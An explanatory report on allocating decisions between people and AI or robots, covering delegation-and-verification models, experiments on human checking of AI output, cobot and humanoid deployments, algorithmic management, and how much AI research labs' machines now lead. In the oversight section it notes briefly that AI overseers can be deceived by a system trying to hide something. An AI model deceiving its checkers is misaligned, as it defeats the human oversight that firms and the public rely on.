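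*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, considers a firm that must give the final say to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the firm wants, but the firm is more likely to let the person decide if it needs them to make the effort to learn about the options. In that case, it may also spend less on making the AI reliable, because a more reliable AI can weaken the person's reason to make that effort.

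Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the worker choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. In their illustrative case, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 8 points to the worker and failure costs 6, while the firm gains 14 or loses 12. The firm also bears 30 per cent of the cost of the worker's effort. If doing the task by hand costs the worker 2 points of effort, the model gives these results:

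| | Value to the worker | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does the task by hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| AI does it, and nobody checks | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI does it, and a skilled checker catches 59% of its errors | 4.1 | 8.6 |

When a worker is good at checking the AI's output, both the worker and the firm are better off. A worker who is bad at checking gains too little from it to bother, so they give the task to the AI and don't check the result. This leaves the firm worse off than it was without the AI.

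The change can also be sudden. A poor checker does the manual work themselves if it takes 1.3 points of effort, but hands all of it to the AI if it takes 1.5, and the success rate falls from 75 to 65 per cent. Nobody in the model misjudges or overtrusts the AI, so a warning about automation bias wouldn't help, but making checks easier might. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

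### Recruiters with better and worse software

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether a better machine makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters at an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each candidate was good enough at maths to interview. He could score their answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills.

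He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three systems, and told those with a system how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The results cover the last 32 and adjust for differences between the recruiters.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
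| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the theory, although both groups clicked to see more information almost equally often.

The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is much weaker. The gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the worse system did better on a ten-point score that also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was borderline statistically significant.

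Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters lost about ten percentage points of accuracy by overruling the 85 per cent system. The table shows that they lost even more by overruling the nearly perfect one. A firm that cared only about accuracy should therefore have used the better system alone, rather than buying a worse one to keep its recruiters attentive.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said that the better system performed "very well" and the other "well". They also differed in several other phrases, so it isn't clear what the recruiters responded to. He is more confident about the difference in time.

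The experiment left out some reasons to employ a recruiter. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that help applicants tailor their CVs to get past screening software, and a recruiter might notice a CV written for that purpose. To include this benefit when calculating whether human review pays, a firm would have to estimate how often applicants submit such CVs and how often recruiters notice them.

### Do people and AI do better together?

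Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two working together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a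 task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

The 0.54 loss is relative to the AI alone, and a better AI raises that standard. Compared with people alone, the combination helped more when the AI was the stronger partner. *Humanwashing* (2026) therefore reads too much into these averages when it infers that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the experiments used simple classifiers, so the effects may differ in size with current systems.

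Tests with newer models show that people still notice some things the models miss, but that this is hard to use. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items. Using each side's confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points above the AI alone.

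Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to the oversight of AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer from three people on each. These groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 per cent. Only the group was right on 12.7 per cent of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent. A firm that always let the group overrule Sonnet would be 2.8 points less accurate than one that used Sonnet alone. A firm that picked the right answer whenever either the group or Sonnet had it would reach 78 per cent.

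Shi and colleagues tried to build a rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People who saw the AI's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7 per cent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6 per cent for groups that saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, with reasons. If the reviewer of the hazard labels had these catch rates, then at an error rate of 2 per cent the benefit of review would fall from $7.34 to $4.12 a label, barely enough to cover the cost of the review.

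These figures may not apply to ordinary work. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for AI, so people in a firm would probably have fewer errors to correct. The participants came from an online pool, and specialists might catch more errors. The study also did not establish that the suggestions caused the difference.

Evidence from medicine is more favourable to combining people and machines. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups did better than doctors or AI models alone, because the two made different mistakes. Groups with several doctors and several models did best. A hospital might pay for several opinions on a difficult diagnosis, but the chemical supplier couldn't afford them for each label.

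### Will people's time to check become scarce?

Catalini and colleagues argue that human checking will become the main limit on what an economy can get from AI. More computing power makes it cheaper to produce work, but checking still takes people's time. In their model,

cost of checking = wage × time until the result is known / checker's experience

A programmer learns within moments whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good bet. Experienced checkers work faster but earn more. If doubling a checker's experience halves the time needed but triples the wage, checking costs 1.5 times as much. Catalini and colleagues also worry that firms are automating the junior jobs in which future checkers would learn. They cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that fewer people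 are starting out, but it doesn't yet show a shortage of experts.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how much of a machine's output gets checked when people can't keep up:

share checked = share machines can check + remaining share × (human capacity / human workload)

If machines can check 20 per cent of AI agents' output and people have time to check half of the rest, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent. If the agents then double their output and the firm hires nobody, the share checked falls to 40 per cent.

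The same formula supports the opposite case. If machines become able to check 80 per cent of the work while output doubles, the share checked rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 per cent. This is plausible for work with a clear test of success, such as code with good automatic tests. Catalini and colleagues accept that machines can do a check once people can turn it into a measurable test. They also accept that people can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

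Where no such test exists, a firm might have a second AI check the first. Shi and colleagues' results give this some support. On their test items, at least one of Sonnet and Google's Gemini was right 74.9 per cent of the time. When either model was paired with people, the figure was 78.1 to 79.1 per cent. People therefore offered only three or four points more potential for correction, and a second model is likely to cost much less than three people.

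However, the two models tended to make the same mistakes more often than a model and a person did. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker with the same blind spots as the AI it checks creates false confidence. Xu and colleagues add that AI overseers can be deceived, which matters most when the system they check might try to hide something.

For the chemical supplier, the value of human review depends on how many errors the AI checker misses. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 per cent of labels wrong and a cheap AI checker catches 40 per cent of those errors, leaving 0.3 per cent of labels wrong. A person who catches half of the remaining errors saves the firm and outsiders together 0.3% × 50% × $2,500 = $3.75 a label. That is less than the $4 cost of review, so human review is no longer worthwhile, even counting everyone's losses. But if the checker tends to miss the kinds of errors the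 agent makes, and catches only 10 per cent of them, human review saves $5.63 a label, which is more than it costs.

The firm would struggle to tell these cases apart by reviewing a small random sample of labels. If it reviewed 2,000 labels and its reviewer caught half of the errors, it would find about three in the first case and four or five in the second. It would learn more by planting 200 known errors. If these resembled the agent's own errors, the checker would catch about 80 of them in the first case and 20 in the second.

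## How much control workers keep in practice

A firm that keeps people working alongside its machines still has to settle how much those people decide, and more factories face this question each year. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, reports a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. Installations rose by 12 per cent in the United States but fell by 19 per cent in Japan and 8 per cent in Germany. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

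Manufacturers now have an average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea has 1,066. These counts are a poor measure of workers' control, because a welding robot behind a fence and a cobot working beside someone each count as one robot.

### Humanoids at work

Shipments of humanoid robots have grown much faster, from a small base. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites estimates from the market research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. About 70 per cent went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. That leaves roughly 7,500 for real work, which is more than the 3,000 or so in the whole of 2025 but fewer than the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories install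 in five days.

Humanoid robots in real workplaces do narrow jobs. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, robots from the American company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved over 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution centre. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028.

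BMW is continuing its trials. BMW Group (2026) announced a project with the newer Figure 03 robot at Spartanburg. The company also planned a pilot in Leipzig with AEON, a wheeled humanoid that would help assemble high-voltage batteries.

The trials offer little direct evidence of how humanoids compare with people for speed. BMW's 90,000 parts come to about 390 per working day, but that average depends on both how many hours the robots ran and how fast they worked. The Chinese car maker Xiaomi has published success rates for its humanoids. According to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), they succeed 98 per cent of the time at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, one percentage point behind people, which means they fail about twice as often. They fail one time in ten at sorting console covers and folding bins.

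People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a worker on a line making car safety equipment took about 18 seconds to tap holes in a seat-belt component, while a robot called the G2 took as little as 12.9. At those speeds, the robot would finish 279 parts an hour and the worker 200. But this is the robot's best time on a single repetitive task, so it doesn't show that the robot would keep its lead over a shift. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts warn humanoids may not bring the efficiency gains their supporters promise.

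Lou Lingtong, who manages a Chinese company that makes sewing robots, told People's Daily that humanoids perform individual processes well but can't run an entire production flow without people. So many workers will probably work beside robots for the next few years, and someone will have to decide what the robots do and how fast they work.

### Giving operators a say over a cobot

Decision latitude is how much say workers have over the order, pace and method of their own work. Evidence on how cobots affect it is limited. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (2025) reviewed 46 studies of stress and mental workload among people who work with cobots. All but two took place in laboratories, and the studies identified only 61 of their 1,031 participants as workers. The review lists the cobot's speed among the factors affecting both stress and workload,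 so it matters who sets it.

Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025), in *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, tested how much control people keep when they can choose for themselves. Forty Dutch students, most of them on technical courses, played workers at a firm that makes customised keyboards. Each student assembled five keyboards by hand, inserting 40 keys into each, and then made the same five with a cobot. They had seven and a half minutes per keyboard, and each keyboard had to be free of errors when they first handed it in.

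The cobot could do four tasks: fetch the keyboard, scan its barcode, collect the keys in the right order, and inspect the result. The researchers measured how much the operator and cobot depended on each other by counting the tasks they shared, from 0 when the operator did everything by hand to 4 when the cobot took part in every task. They randomly assigned the students to three versions of the workstation. In the first, students could only pause the cobot, and it always took part in all four tasks. In the second, they could also change its speed and take tasks back from it. In the third, they could reprogram it as well.

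| | Pause only | Speed and tasks too | Program too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Keyboards made faster than by hand | 16 of 75 | 28 of 64 | 21 of 59 |
| Net change in keyboards on time and free of errors | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| Students who passed all situation awareness tests | 9 of 15 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 12 |
| Students who handled most of the cobot's planted errors | 6 of 15 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

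Students who could only pause the cobot hardly ever did so. They rated their own autonomy much lower than in manual work, and ten of them said that a pause button wasn't enough. Most also missed the cobot's planted errors, which were wrong keys that they should have left in their sockets. The cobot was slow and otherwise faultless, and Wolffgramm and colleagues think that students assumed its output was right and thought about other things.

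Students in the second group, who had more freedom, mainly tried to save time. Twelve of the 13 made the cobot faster. Ten took back tasks they thought they could do faster themselves, usually fetching and scanning, and left the cobot to collect the keys and inspect the keyboard. The most common arrangement therefore had two shared tasks instead of four. But several students then struggled to keep up with the pace they had chosen, and this group did worst on situation awareness.

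Half of the third group changed the program. Two of them did it without help and introduced new faults, such as missing keys. Although they had the right to improve the program, six students said they had deliberately left it alone because of the deadline.

The third group's good score on planted errors is a poor measure of how closely the students were watching. Some had deleted the faulty step from the program, so the cobot no longer picked up the wrong keys. In a factory, deleting the step would be better than watching closely, because an operator who removes the cause of an error doesn't have to catch it again.

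Wolffgramm and colleagues conclude that productivity improved strongly where students had more latitude, but students in every group made most of their keyboards more slowly with the cobot than without it. By the study's own criteria, only four of the 40 had both better performance and better working conditions with the cobot than by hand, though incomplete questionnaires may have hidden a few others. The groups were also so small that chance could explain the differences in awareness and error-catching. Everyone used the cobot second, so they had already practised the task but still had to learn the controls. The study is most useful as a record of what beginners do with latitude in their first 45 minutes. Experienced operators might choose a more sustainable pace, or their manager might set it.

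### Letting the robot assign the work

People don't always want more control. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez, Clarke and colleagues, 2015), participants built kits in a team with a robot and another person. In one condition, the participant decided who did each task and when. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In a third, the robot assigned all the tasks.

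The robot was better at assigning work than the participants were, and teams finished sooner when it had some control over the assignments. Participants also preferred to leave the decision to the robot. When they did assign the work, they tended to give themselves more than their share if one of their teammates was a robot.

In later experiments, Gombolay, Bair, Huang and Shah (2017, *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*) found that the more of the scheduling the robot handled, the less people knew about what the team was doing. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation for slow takeovers, that people lose track of a task when they receive decisions instead of making them. If the robot broke down halfway through, the person reassigning its tasks might not know which ones it had finished.

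Participants had good reasons to give up control in this study. The robot was designed to help the team finish, the session was short, and nobody's wages depended on the result. Their preference is weak evidence that employees would welcome software their employer uses to assign work and judge their speed.

### Software that sets the pace

Researchers call the use of such software algorithmic management. The broadest recent evidence is an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports that about 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. The definition includes ordinary scheduling software, so these figures don't show how many firms let software set the pace of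 work.

The survey's respondents were managers, and most thought the tools improved their decisions. But more than a quarter worried that they couldn't easily follow the tools' reasoning, and a similar share worried that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Some of the control that workers lose may therefore not pass to their managers.

In warehouses the effects can be physical. Where robots bring shelves to a fixed station, the worker no longer walks the aisles choosing a route. A screen shows the next item, and another shelf arrives as soon as the last one leaves. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40 per cent less common with robots, but less severe ones were 77 per cent more common. One plausible explanation is that robots take over heavy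 and dangerous work and leave people repeating a few movements faster. The comparison is observational, so the two kinds of warehouse may differ in other ways.

Workers may not know what pace the firm expects. California requires warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota they must meet, and in 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to do so at two sites. Amazon appealed and said that it had no fixed quotas, but assessed workers over a long period against the performance of the rest of their site. If so, workers can't know in advance how fast they must work, and anyone who speeds up to be safe raises the standard for everyone else.

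The keyboard students had a timer and knew their deadline, and most could change how they met it. A picker who knows neither the target nor the next task has much less freedom in how to work, even though a person still does the picking.

### Research led by machines

AI laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work machines lead. Three companies measure different things.

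| | What the company counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work that its model Claude led under human supervision | Its AI research and development | 26% in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | All code changes | About 88% |
| OpenAI | Tasks that agents finished unaided | Research tasks handed to agents that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October 2026 |

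Anthropic published its estimate in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The Google DeepMind figure appears in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and the OpenAI figure appears in the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

OpenAI's 46 per cent, Anthropic's 26 per cent and the 12 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes that needed nobody cannot be used to rank the three laboratories, because a single laboratory could report all three numbers for the same week. Suppose its work that week would take people 1,000 hours. Staff give the agents 100 tasks of three hours each, and the agents finish 46 of them unaided. That is 46 per cent by OpenAI's measure, although it covers only 138 of the 1,000 hours. The agents also lead another 122 hours of work with occasional help from people, so they lead 260 hours in total, or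 26 per cent. The laboratory also makes 400 changes to its code, and people steer or contribute to 352 of them, or 88 per cent, which leaves 12 per cent that needed nobody.

Each measure also has a weakness. Anthropic's measure relies on ratings by its own models, which may count too much as leading. Google DeepMind's measure treats a change that an engineer steered with one sentence the same as a change the engineer mostly wrote. AI already wrote most of the company's production code, so a person can be involved in nearly every change while typing very little.

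The overall success rate of OpenAI's agents depends on which tasks people choose to hand over. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. If staff gave them equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52 per cent. If three-quarters were monitoring tasks, it would be 65.5 per cent, even if the agents had not improved.

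Trends within one company are more informative. Anthropic's estimate was under 1 per cent in February, and OpenAI's was 23 per cent in March. A change in the raters or the mix of tasks could explain part of these increases, but it could hardly explain Anthropic's rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. Machines are leading more of the research at these companies than they did at the start of the year.

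Researchers have not necessarily lost control to the same extent, because the figures mostly cover two of the five things "control" can mean, choosing the next action and carrying it out. A researcher who hands over a three-hour task still picks the task, judges the result and can take the task back. The division is nearly reversed in the warehouse, where the picker carries out every movement. A measure like Anthropic's might find that machines led very little of the physical work there, even though software chooses each item and the firm decides what counts as slow.

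### Worker, manager and maker

When a worker loses control of a decision, it may pass to the manager or to the machine's maker. In the keyboard experiment, the researchers filled both roles. They set the deadline, as a manager would, and it kept six students from changing the program. They also determined what anyone could change, as a maker would, and three students proposed useful improvements that weren't technically possible during the session. Giving operators formal discretion would not have removed either limit.

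In a real plant, control over the robots is divided between firms. BMW decided where to try Figure AI's robots, but the two companies develop the newer model's work in parallel, at the plant and at Figure AI. Figure AI retired the earlier robots. A line worker who notices that a humanoid keeps misplacing the same part may be able to stop it, as a remote operator can advise a stuck self-driving car. But to keep the error from recurring, the manager may have to persuade another company to retrain the robot.

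The manager also decides what happens to the time a machine saves. A cobot that collects keys could give an operator a minute to check the last keyboard, or the firm could take a minute off the deadline. Shortening the deadline may be more profitable, at least while the firm doesn't bear the full cost of missed errors and strained workers. The operator would then have the same controls over the cobot but less time to use them.

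AI laboratories are unusual employers because they make the AI systems their workers use. If a researcher at Anthropic finds that Claude keeps making the same mistake, their employer can retrain it. A programmer elsewhere can choose what to delegate to Claude, within the permissions a manager has set, but can only report such a mistake and wait for the next version.
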